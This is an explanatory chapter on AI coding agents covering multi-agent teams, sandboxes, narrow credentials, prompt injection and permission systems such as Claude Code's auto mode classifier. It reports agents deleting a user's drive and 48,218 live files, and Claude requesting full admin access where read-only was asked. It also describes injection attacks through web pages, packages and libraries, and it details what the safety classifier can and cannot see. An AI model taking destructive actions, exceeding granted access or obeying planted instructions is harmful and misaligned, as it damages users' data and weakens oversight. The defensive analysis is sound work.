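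Agents are also more reliable when a program can check the answer, partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training rewards the successful ones. Newsroom America explains that this has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check which attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to show. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

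Splitting a big job into small ones helps when someone or something checks each piece and sends the bad ones back before the next piece builds on them. On Mythos Preview's curve, a three-hour task has about an 80% chance of success, and a 45-minute task has about 93%. Without checks, if the job needs four 45-minute pieces and they fail independently, the chance that all four are right is about 75%, slightly worse than doing the job in one go.

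## Dividing a task among several agents

A coding agent can also divide the job itself. Acting as the lead, it starts a sub-agent for each piece and combines the results. Developers use teams like this to finish faster or to handle a job that is too long for one agent's context. It isn't obvious that the result will be better, because a team uses far more computing than one agent, and a single agent given the same amount might do just as well.

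### How a lead agent divides the work

Products differ in the details, but the process usually goes something like this:

1. The lead reads the request, explores the project and decides on the pieces.
2. It writes a brief for each piece, and the harness starts a sub-agent whose context contains that brief and little else.
3. Each sub-agent runs its own loop in a separate working copy of the repository. With Git this can be a worktree, an extra folder with its own branch that shares the project's history.
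4. When a sub-agent finishes, the lead receives a report and the changed code.
5. The lead merges the changes, sorts out any conflicts and runs the tests. It may also start a verifier agent, a sub-agent whose job is to test or challenge another agent's work.
6. If a piece fails, the lead sends it back or writes a new brief.

Giving sub-agents separate contexts saves space in the lead agent's context. Suppose a sub-agent reads 40 files to find out where the shop's software calculates an order's total. It can report the answer in two sentences, and the lead's context has to hold only those two sentences. MCP Directory's *Antigravity 2.0* (2026) gives this as the reason why Antigravity's sub-agents have isolated contexts. Cursor makes a similar argument about long jobs, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. A lone agent has to keep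 track of both the overall goal and the current step, which may be why it drifts.

The drawback is that a sub-agent knows only what the lead agent has told it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built a harness of this kind to compare teams with single agents. Its sub-agents don't receive the full task description and can't see each other's conversations.

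Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that, in theory, this should put teams at a disadvantage. They rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that rewriting a message can lose information about its source but can't add any. A brief is a rewritten version of the request, so a single agent that made perfect use of its context should do at least as well as a team with the same number of tokens for reasoning. Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent's use of its context gets worse.

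### Orchestrator and /swarm

On 12 November 2026, Google introduced Orchestrator, a feature of Antigravity that switches between models within a task. According to Diario TI's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, the stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first plans in a read-only phase. The faster, cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen then edits the code, updates packages and runs the tests. If Hydrogen runs into problems, control goes back to Carbon. Mynavi News' *Google Antigravity、AIモデルの役割分担を選択可能に* (2026) reports that by the end of the month subscribers could choose the two models themselves, including Anthropic's Claude models.

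Handing work back to the stronger model helps only with problems that are detected. A failing test would presumably trigger the handoff, but it may not happen if Hydrogen misreads the plan and the tests still pass.

Google says that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents do with command-line tools, Orchestrator finished 19% faster than Carbon alone and used 24% less of the user's quota, with a success rate close to Carbon's (Kumari, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*, 2026). LSDI's *Google Antigravity, Gemini coordina agenti per pianificare e testare codice* (2026) notes that these figures have not been independently confirmed.

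Whether a "close" success rate is good enough depends on who checks the work. The saving in quota per successful task would disappear only if the success rate also fell by about 24%, so there is probably a saving on this benchmark. But suppose Carbon failed at 5 tasks in 100 and Orchestrator at 8. Their success rates of 95% and 92% would look close, but an owner who checked nothing would end up with 60% more failures using Orchestrator.

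The other feature, /swarm, turns one prompt into a team of agents that work in parallel. IBTimes Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* reports that users can assign Carbon to the architecture and code review while other agents build and test changes. Each agent gets its own workspace so parallel edits don't overlap. Google released /swarm as a preview on 10 November after five weeks of internal testing. The company's demonstrations, such as an interactive exhibition about the building of the Eiffel Tower, show that a team can produce something impressive from one prompt, but not how often it succeeds.

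In an earlier demonstration, in May, Google (2026) asked a team of agents to build an operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free version of the game Doom. According to MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), the run cost $916.92, and Google warned subscribers on its $200-a-month plan that a couple of tasks for such a team would use up their weekly quota.

### What goes wrong in a team

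*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), an early catalogue of such failures, sorts them into 14 types under three headings: badly specified tasks and roles, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the results. All three have also occurred in later trials with much stronger models.

Cursor has published figures on conflicting edits from an old and a new version of its agent swarm, which it asked to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual. *Cursor Agent Swarms* (dsebastien) reports that the old swarm made 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes) and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, 7,771 of them in a single file. The new swarm made 1,000 commits and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts.

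Separate working copies stop agents from overwriting each other's files, but the conflict may come back at the merge. Git reports a conflict only when two agents have changed the same lines. At the shop, one sub-agent might write a script that stores totals in cents while another writes an email summary that reads them as dollars. The two files would merge without a conflict, and the owner would get an email that lists a $190 order as $19,000.

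The old swarm also duplicated a lot of work. It produced three packages for handling SQL, the database query language, and its engine had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 in the new version. Cursor calls this a "split-brain design", where two planning agents unknowingly build the same idea in different places. In response, Cursor had planners record their decisions in shared design documents and linked the code to those documents.

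The lead agent can also leave a user's constraint out of a brief. Say the owner has decided that when an order changes, the nightly job must add a correcting entry to the accounts and never overwrite the old one. The lead puts this in the plan, and she approves it. The lead then tells the sub-agent handling changed orders: "If an order's total has changed, update the accounts." The sub-agent overwrites the old total, which is a reasonable reading of the brief.

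A verifier working from the same brief would probably pass this code, since the accounts now show the new total. To catch the mistake, it would need the approved plan or the owner's words. The owner can't easily catch it either, because she approved the plan and may never see the briefs. Copying the user's constraints word for word into every brief seems well worth the few extra tokens.

Errors also get through when the lead agent doesn't wait for its workers. Samway and colleagues tried a version of their harness in which the lead could keep working while its workers ran. With minimal instructions, the lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished, and it scored about 6 points lower than a lead that had to wait. Telling the lead to collect every report first eliminated the difference.

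Adding reviewers has limited benefits. The Decoder reports that Cursor gave one reviewer the worker's full transcript, another only the output and a third only the codebase. None caught everything, but together they were more reliable. Variety among reviewers seems to matter more than their number. Samway and colleagues found that adding verifiers beyond four helped little. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that single agents did about as well at code review as teams of specialised reviewers, and sometimes better.

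### Sixteen agents build a C compiler

In early 2026 Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 build a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into something a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

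The agents worked without a lead agent. Each ran in its own container with its own copy of the repository and no internet access, and claimed a task by writing a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Nobody approved individual actions. One agent accidentally shut down the loop that was running it, which did no harm outside its container.

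Carlini supervised the agents through tests. He says most of his effort went into the environment around the agents, including high-quality test suites he found and new checks he wrote when he saw the agents making mistakes. He argues that the checks must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Towards the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added an automated pipeline with stricter rules.

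Parallel work went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because this was effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. This let the agents work in parallel again, looking for faults in different files.

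That fix depended on having a correct compiler to compare against, and most new software has no such reference. The shop, for example, has no existing program to check its accounts against.

The finished compiler still had substantial gaps:

- It used GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the agents couldn't make that code small enough.
- Its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were buggy.
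- It couldn't build every project, so it wasn't a full replacement for an existing compiler.
- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because fixes frequently broke something else. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Carlini was uneasy because, he writes, it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, which is rarely the case.

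### Porting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic's Claude Code depends on it. In July 2026, Bun's co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, described how he had used agents to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the port took 11 days.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* recounts how Sumner divided Bun's Rust rewrite among four worktrees with 16 agents in each. Every commit went through two adversarial reviews, which were meant to find faults. The agents weren't allowed to run slow commands, including Rust's build tool. They rewrote everything in about two days, but none of it compiled. Fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors took about another 12 hours.

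The errors aren't surprising, since nobody had run the compiler. But two reviews of every commit still left about 1,600 mistakes that a program could find, so it would be unwise to treat agents that read code as a substitute for running it.

Sumner had an advantage few projects have, an existing test suite of a million assertions (individual checks) that could also test the Rust version because it didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The old code also defined what the new code should do, so a port like this is very unlikely to have the kind of gap that left changed orders out of the nightly job's plan.

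In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' work, reading the outputs by hand and having Claude change the process when he found problems. No single person could have read the million lines of new code in that time, so he relied on the tests and the reviewing agents to check it.

The result seems to have held up. Sumner says Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code. BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days*, a weak source, reports that over 13,000 "unsafe" calls remained, where Rust's usual protection against memory errors is switched off. Sumner reportedly replied that Bun needs many of them to work with code in C and C++, and that his team would reduce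 the number to about 10,000.

### One agent or several?

Neither trial compared teams with a single agent given the same budget, so they can't show that the teams were necessary. Researchers have made that comparison on smaller tasks, and teams usually had a small advantage or none.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) found that teams of agents did better than one agent at financial analysis, which splits into independent parts, and worse at planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. *PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, describes the same pattern and lists sequential software tasks among those where teams did worse. In its 358 comparisons between a team and a single attempt by one model, teams scored slightly lower on average and won 37% of the time. When the single model could make several attempts, teams won 24% of 360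 comparisons. Many of these comparisons don't involve coding, and half of the 358 come from a single study.

Wang et al. (2026), in *CodeTeam*, found that their own team of agents did slightly better than a single agent at building whole repositories with the same amount of computing. The team passed 48.25% of the tests and the single agent 45.80%, but neither completed any task in full. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team only tied with a single agent despite using two to three times as much computing. The effect also depends on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), which deals with code that comes with a proof of its correctness, splitting the work helped Gemini 3 but made Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 worse.

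The study by Samway and colleagues is the most useful one for deciding how to use a team of agents. They gave agents 200 finished programs with documentation but no source code, and asked for working copies. Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Most teams were also slower, and those whose lead waited for its workers took more than three times as long as one agent. The budgets weren't equal, so a single agent might have matched the teams' scores with more money.

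To see where extra money did the most good, they compared each team with the single agent and divided its gain in score by its extra cost. Of the three GPT-5.6 models they used, Sol is the strongest and Luna the cheapest. Sol was the lead in every row of the table.

| Stage handed to workers | Workers' model | Points gained per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sol | 3.8 |
| Planning, coding and verification | Sol | 1.4 |
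| Planning | Luna | 51.0 |
| Coding | Luna | −12.0 |

Delegating only the planning scored as well as delegating everything, and cost half as much. Cheap models were good value as planners because they only gathered information for the lead agent to use, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol working alone.

This raises doubts about Orchestrator, which has the strong model plan and the cheap one write the code. Cursor used the same division in some of its SQLite runs, and it reports that every mix of models produced similar quality, at very different costs. That may be because SQLite's manual specifies what the program must do, which left less for a weak model to misunderstand. Hydrogen may also be closer to Carbon in ability than Luna is to Sol. But Cursor and Google both sell the arrangement they tested, and until someone independent tests Orchestrator, it would be sensible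 to review Hydrogen's code as carefully as any cheap model's.

The planning result also depends on the task. Agents in the main experiment had to discover what each program did by trying it out, and that work is easy to share among many agents. On a second, much smaller benchmark, where the files and function outlines already existed, extra agents were most useful for writing the code.

A single agent can write a nightly job of a couple of hundred lines. A cheap sub-agent could still be useful before the lead agent writes the plan, to find out what the shop's software does when a customer changes an order.

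## Running commands: sandboxes, credentials and hostile input

To test the nightly job, the agent has to run it. The harness lets the agent do this through a terminal, which takes typed commands and returns their output. Unless somebody has set extra limits, these commands have the same rights as the user who started the agent. If the owner starts it on her own laptop, its commands can reach:

- every file her account can open, including her tax records and the backup drive she left plugged in
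- every network address the laptop can connect to, including the live accounting database
- every stored credential her account can read, such as keys, login tokens and passwords saved in settings files

The credentials let the agent act on systems beyond the laptop. If a programmer once saved the password for the live accounts in a settings file, an agent looking for the database's address will probably open that file. It can then change the live accounts, although nobody decided to give it that access. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives the general warning that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment offers.

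An agent told to touch only staging would probably comply, but this depends on the model keeping track of the instruction and identifying staging correctly. Permission prompts depend on a person's judgement, and automatic action review depends on a second model's. It is safer to have the operating system, the network or the database block forbidden actions, because the block holds even when the model is wrong about what it is doing.

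### Sandboxes for individual commands

The lightest kind of sandbox applies to one command at a time. The harness has the operating system run the command under restrictions, which also apply to any program the command starts. If any of these programs tries to change files outside the permitted folders, the operating system returns an error, whatever the command looked like. A script called "tidy up" that tries to delete one of those files fails just as an explicit delete command would.

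Network limits usually rely on a proxy, a program that relays traffic and checks each address against a list. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no direct connection to the internet, and the proxy's list of allowed addresses starts empty.

The defaults differ a good deal between products. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe these for agents running on the user's own computer:

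| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No | Yes |
| Works directly on Windows | No, only inside a Linux layer called WSL2 | Yes |
| Folders that commands can change | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
| Network | Each new address needs approval | Off |
| The project's Git folder | Mostly open to changes | Read-only |

A harness can let sandboxed commands run without asking the user, which saves some trouble, but the sandbox also breaks things. DeepakNess, a blogger who tried an early version of Antigravity's sandbox, turned it off because it kept asking him to run a command that changed the ownership of his files. In a post on Google's forum, *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules*, another user complained that the sandbox blocked a project's own copy of Python, and worked around this by disabling part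 of the project's Git settings between commits. These are only two users' experiences, but they show how people end up switching off a safeguard that interrupts ordinary work.

The nightly job would run into a similar problem. Most database drivers, the components programs use to connect to a database, don't use the proxy. In Claude Code's sandbox, they can't connect even to allowed addresses, so the agent can't test the job against the staging database. Anthropic suggests running that one script outside the sandbox and having the user approve each run. But this is the command that could do the most damage to the accounts, and outside the sandbox it has the owner's full access. The agent can also edit the script between runs.

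Several other things get past Claude Code's sandbox in its standard settings:

- Commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain credentials.
- The sandbox covers shell commands only. The agent's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and connectors to outside services run with the user's full access.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the permission mode, a person decides, a second model decides, or the command simply runs.
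- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it.

Users can tighten most of these settings. Anthropic explains that limiting both file access and network access is important because each limit protects the other. A hijacked agent with an open network could send out keys it finds on the disk, and one with open file access could change system files so that a later program gives it network access. Even a short list of allowed addresses leaves some risk. If the list includes github.com, an agent could upload stolen data there, since anyone can open an account.

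Anthropic doesn't consider the per-command sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work, mainly because so much of the agent runs outside it.

### Two losses on developers' own computers

On 27 November 2025, nine days after Google announced Antigravity, the agent reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him as Tassos M, a Greek photographer and graphic designer who knew only a little programming and wanted software to sort photos into folders by rating. He had chosen Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. When the agent tried to clear the project's cache (temporary files that a program can rebuild), it ran a delete command on the whole drive instead of the project's folder, bypassing the Recycle Bin.

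A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project folder would have stopped this, whatever led the agent to the wrong path. He probably couldn't have used one in Antigravity, though. According to the documentation that DeepakNess quotes, its sandbox was initially available only on macOS, and users had to turn it on. On Windows, he would have needed a virtual machine or a spare computer. He had backed up most of the files on another drive.

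The evidence for this case is reasonably good. The Register spoke to him, and he published a video showing the agent's console. Google confirmed that it knew of the report and was investigating. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) records the command but describes the deletion as having "reportedly" happened. The evidence is weakest on the cause. The explanation that the agent aimed at the wrong folder comes from the agent's own apology, written afterward, which doesn't explain how the path went wrong.

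The second loss, in September 2026, happened to a developer who had taken more care. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to delete an old test copy and build a new one.

The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that look normal but lead to another folder on the same computer. These junctions led to the live files. volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent had written its own cleanup script, with a guard against following symbolic links, which are similar pointers. The guard didn't recognise junctions, so the script followed them and deleted 48,218 live files along with the 7,332 it was supposed to remove.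 According to the logs the developer posted, the run took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second, so he had little chance of stopping it by watching.

The script also deleted most of the local Git repository. Git could still list 7,221 file names, but their contents were gone. As Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out, a repository on the same computer isn't an independent backup, because one operation can destroy both the files and their history.

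A permission prompt probably would not have prevented this. The script looked careful and had a guard against links, so a reviewer would have needed to know that the guard missed junctions. A sandbox checks where a deletion lands, so it could have prevented the loss, but only with the right settings. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, and by default it allows changes anywhere in the folder where the agent started. If that folder held both the test copy and the live files, the sandbox would have permitted every deletion. The developer needed to give the agent write access to the test copy alone. Codex's default of keeping the Git folder read-only would probably have saved the history, and a copy on another machine would have saved it regardless of the sandbox.

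This case is less well verified than the Antigravity one. It rests on a single Reddit post, since deleted. The news articles retell that post, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. The headline of a second TechRadar article, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, includes the word "allegedly". The account is technically plausible, and its numbers are consistent. Users have posted similar stories about other products, such as *CRITICAL BUG*, about a C: drive lost to Antigravity in July 2026, and *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, where one user reports losing 700 GB. Both are unverified, but if even some of these accounts are true, the problem isn't confined to one company's agent.

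### Containers, virtual machines and cloud sessions

A stronger approach is to put the entire agent inside the boundary, including its file tools and connectors. A container gives a group of programs their own files and network rules, but they still share the core of the computer's operating system. A virtual machine goes further and runs a separate operating system. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends one of these, or a sandbox around the whole Claude Code process, when nobody is approving actions.

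A container or a virtual machine would have protected Tassos M's drive, provided he had shared only the project folder with it. Most of the work is in the setup, when the developer has to reinstall the project's tools inside the container, decide which folders to share, and list the network addresses the agent needs. A virtual machine generally takes more effort than a container.

The agent can still damage whatever the developer shares with it. If it can write to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings, it could also plant a command that runs outside the sandbox the next time somebody starts the program. Anthropic therefore advises blocking changes to those files and, after an unattended run, reviewing everything the agent could write to. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs inside a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including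 the user's Codex login. It recommends this arrangement only for trusted code.

Cloud sessions avoid most of the setup because the vendor supplies the machine. In Codex's cloud version, the machine starts with network access and any secrets it needs to install the project's components. Before the agent begins, OpenAI removes the secrets and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, turns off network access. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the agent's machine, and a proxy issues credentials that only give access to the repository.

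An agent on a cloud machine without the accounting password is about as safe for the shop's accounts as an agent can be. But it can't connect to staging either, so it can't check that the nightly job works. Someone has to give it a credential for that, and the risk then depends on what the credential allows.

### Credentials that can do less

For testing, the owner's programmer could create a database login that can read sample orders and add entries to the staging copy of the accounts, but can't alter or delete anything or access the live database. The password could expire after an hour. The narrow rights limit what the agent can do by mistake, and the expiry limits how long a thief could use a stolen password. The finished job needs a longer-lasting credential for production, but the programmer can install it on the server where the job runs, so the agent never has to see it.

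Setting this up takes time, and somebody has to work out exactly which rights the task needs. Leaving that to the agent would be unwise. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The company's automatic action review caught the mismatch.

Another option is to let a command use a credential without holding it. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real token. When a command sends a request to an approved address, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token. If the command sends the placeholder anywhere else, it leaks only a meaningless string. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, a feature Anthropic still labels experimental. The user also has to list each credential, because there is no built-in list. Placeholders don't work for credential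 files on macOS, where Claude Code blocks the file altogether.

OpenAI combines several of these limits when its own staff use Codex. OpenAI (2026) says it requires a sandbox, keeps login credentials in the operating system's protected store, and asks for approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar address. It also blocks Pastebin, a public text-sharing site where an agent could easily post something it shouldn't.

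None of these measures prevents an agent from doing harm with the permissions it still has. An agent that can only add entries to a database can still add 300 duplicates, and one that can only send mail can still email every customer unless the mail service also restricts the recipients.

### Instructions hidden in pages, files and packages

These limits matter even more in a prompt injection, when someone tries to turn the agent against its user. Suppose the agent looks up how to read orders from the shop's software and opens a web page that an attacker controls. The page's technical instructions include a paragraph telling coding agents to upload the project's settings file to a certain address before continuing. If the model follows this instruction, its next tool call sends the file, which contains the database password.

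A bug report or a comment in the code can carry such text too. Packages (ready-made code that a project downloads and uses) are also dangerous because their code runs with the agent's permissions. Willison describes a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests. The request sounds routine, but the helper steals data. He doubts that any version of Claude Code's automatic review could protect against this.

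The theft works only if the agent encounters the hostile material, has access to something worth stealing and can send it out. Blocking connections to unknown addresses stops the agent from sending data to them, and keeping valuable credentials off the machine leaves less to steal. Keeping the agent away from hostile material is harder, because most projects use code from strangers. Codex reduces its exposure somewhat by searching a stored copy of the web by default instead of fetching live pages, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

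AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack on recent agents in which researchers spread instructions through a library's source code. When a developer asked an agent to check the library for security problems, which sounds like a precaution, the instructions led the agent to run the attacker's code on the developer's machine. The attack worked on Claude Code and Codex in their ordinary settings with automatic review on.

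In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. The model runs a harmless-looking program in a folder where the attacker has planted something malicious. Because the model isn't obeying hidden instructions, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's objection that this isn't a classic prompt injection. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to keys or home folders.

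### How often prompt injection succeeds

The best-known comparison comes from Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, but didn't see the 72 scenarios beforehand. Each scenario hid instructions in material the agent would read, and a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory Labs ran every scenario ten times against each model, for a total of 720 attempts per model. The non-zero counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

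| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each | 0% |
| Claude models without auto mode | About 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The gap between the companies is too large to be due to chance, at least on these scenarios. But Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the 5.83% may be out of date. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, without the protections that either company builds into its browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on tasks where it had to work from browser screenshots.

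The table gives little evidence of how much auto mode contributes. Without it, the models already resisted all but about two attacks in 2,160. If the true success rate were 0.09% and auto mode had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing no successes in 2,160 attempts.

Zero in 720 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or one attack in 240. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate *p* at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

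But the 720 attempts weren't independent, because they repeated the same 72 scenarios. If a model recognises a trick once, it will probably recognise it the next nine times. In the extreme case, all ten attempts at a scenario always end the same way, so the repeats add no information and the limit rises to 3/72, or about 4%. If attacks succeeded in one new scenario in 24, a test like this would still record no successes about one time in 20.

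The truth is probably in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts as 720 / (1 + 9*r*), where *r* is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. With *r* at 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131 independent ones, and the limit is 2.3%. Testing three Claude models doesn't solve this, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. The repeats also make Codex's result harder to interpret, because its 42 successes could come from five scenarios that worked nearly every time or from 42 that worked once each.

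Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, which Trajectory Labs had tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker can tune an attack against the current model, discard the versions that fail and use one that works to target thousands of people. Rehberger's attack, which appeared weeks after the test, may be one that the test's scenarios didn't cover. Willison says he would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation. Meanwhile, he is looking for practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

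## Deciding which actions need permission

A sandbox and a narrow credential limit what an agent can reach, but within those limits it can still do things the user doesn't want. Suppose the agent building the nightly job has a login that can delete entries from the staging accounts, and it decides to clear them all before a test. That is fine if the entries are sample data, but if the bookkeeper has spent a week there trying out a new way of recording refunds, that work would be lost. The database would accept the command in either case, so a person or a program has to judge it before it runs.

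### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is for the harness to ask for permission every time and wait for an answer. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files freely, but most edits, commands and network requests need approval. This lets a person stop almost any action, but the work stops whenever that person is away.

The second arrangement is to follow fixed rules. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a team can keep its rules in the project's repository, so that every developer gets the same ones. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require approval. For example, the shop's programmer could let the agent run the project's tests but forbid it to push code. Rules are predictable, and in Claude Code a deny rule holds in every mode. But many rules match only the wording of a command, which is a poor guide to its effect. A rule that allows every command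 beginning with "python" allows any Python program, including one that empties a database. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had this rule. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no checks.

The third approach is automatic action review, in which the harness sends the proposed action and the user's request to a second model, which allows or blocks the action. Unlike a rule, a model can assess whether the user wanted the staging accounts cleared. It will also sometimes be wrong, and it is hard to predict when.

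The last arrangement is to ask nothing and run everything. Anthropic recommends this only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

Claude Code and Codex offer all four in some form:

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Manual mode | "Untrusted" policy, which asks before any command outside a trusted set |
| Follow fixed rules | "Don't ask" mode, which runs approved tools and refuses the rest | The sandbox's limits, with exceptions in a rules file |
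| Let a second model decide | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Ask nothing | Bypass mode | Full Access |

Auto mode reviews most shell commands, while Auto-review reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as OpenAI's examples of editing a file outside the permitted folders or opening a new website. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The other 720 would have prompted the user under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to fit their routine work, instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same thing.

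As of May 2026, Codex sent approval requests to the user unless somebody switched on Auto-review, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI switches it on for its own staff.

Antigravity's project settings can require permission for commands and file access, while its Turbo mode requires none. The photographer who lost his D: drive was using Turbo mode.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order for each action in auto mode:

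1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It sets aside the broadest allow rules, such as the one for every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the agent can read files and edit the project without review. Some protected files, such as settings, are an exception. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project, Claude Code asks the user.
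3. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests and the briefs for sub-agents.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, which is often just the name of the rule it broke.

Claude Code asks the user, rather than the classifier, to approve commands that would delete something critical, such as the user's whole home folder. Since September, it has refused such a command if nobody answers within two minutes.

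The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It generally doesn't see the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the file and web contents so that planted instructions can't influence it directly. As a result, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a piece of information. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

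In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it chooses to block, it evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

By default, auto mode would let the agent install packages that the shop's project already lists and send a password from the settings file to the service it belongs to. It would stop the agent from deploying to production, changing the live database's structure, permanently deleting files that existed before the session, or switching off the pipeline's tests.

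The rules for merging code are less consistent. Auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, but it allows a push directly to the main branch. Anthropic listed such pushes among the blocked actions in March, so it has since relaxed that rule. If the shop's pipeline deploys whatever reaches the main branch, a push could put the nightly job into production before anyone has read it. The programmer can prevent this by protecting the main branch on the server that hosts the repository.

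Users can also set limits in conversation. If the owner writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that her condition has been met. However, the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes her message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

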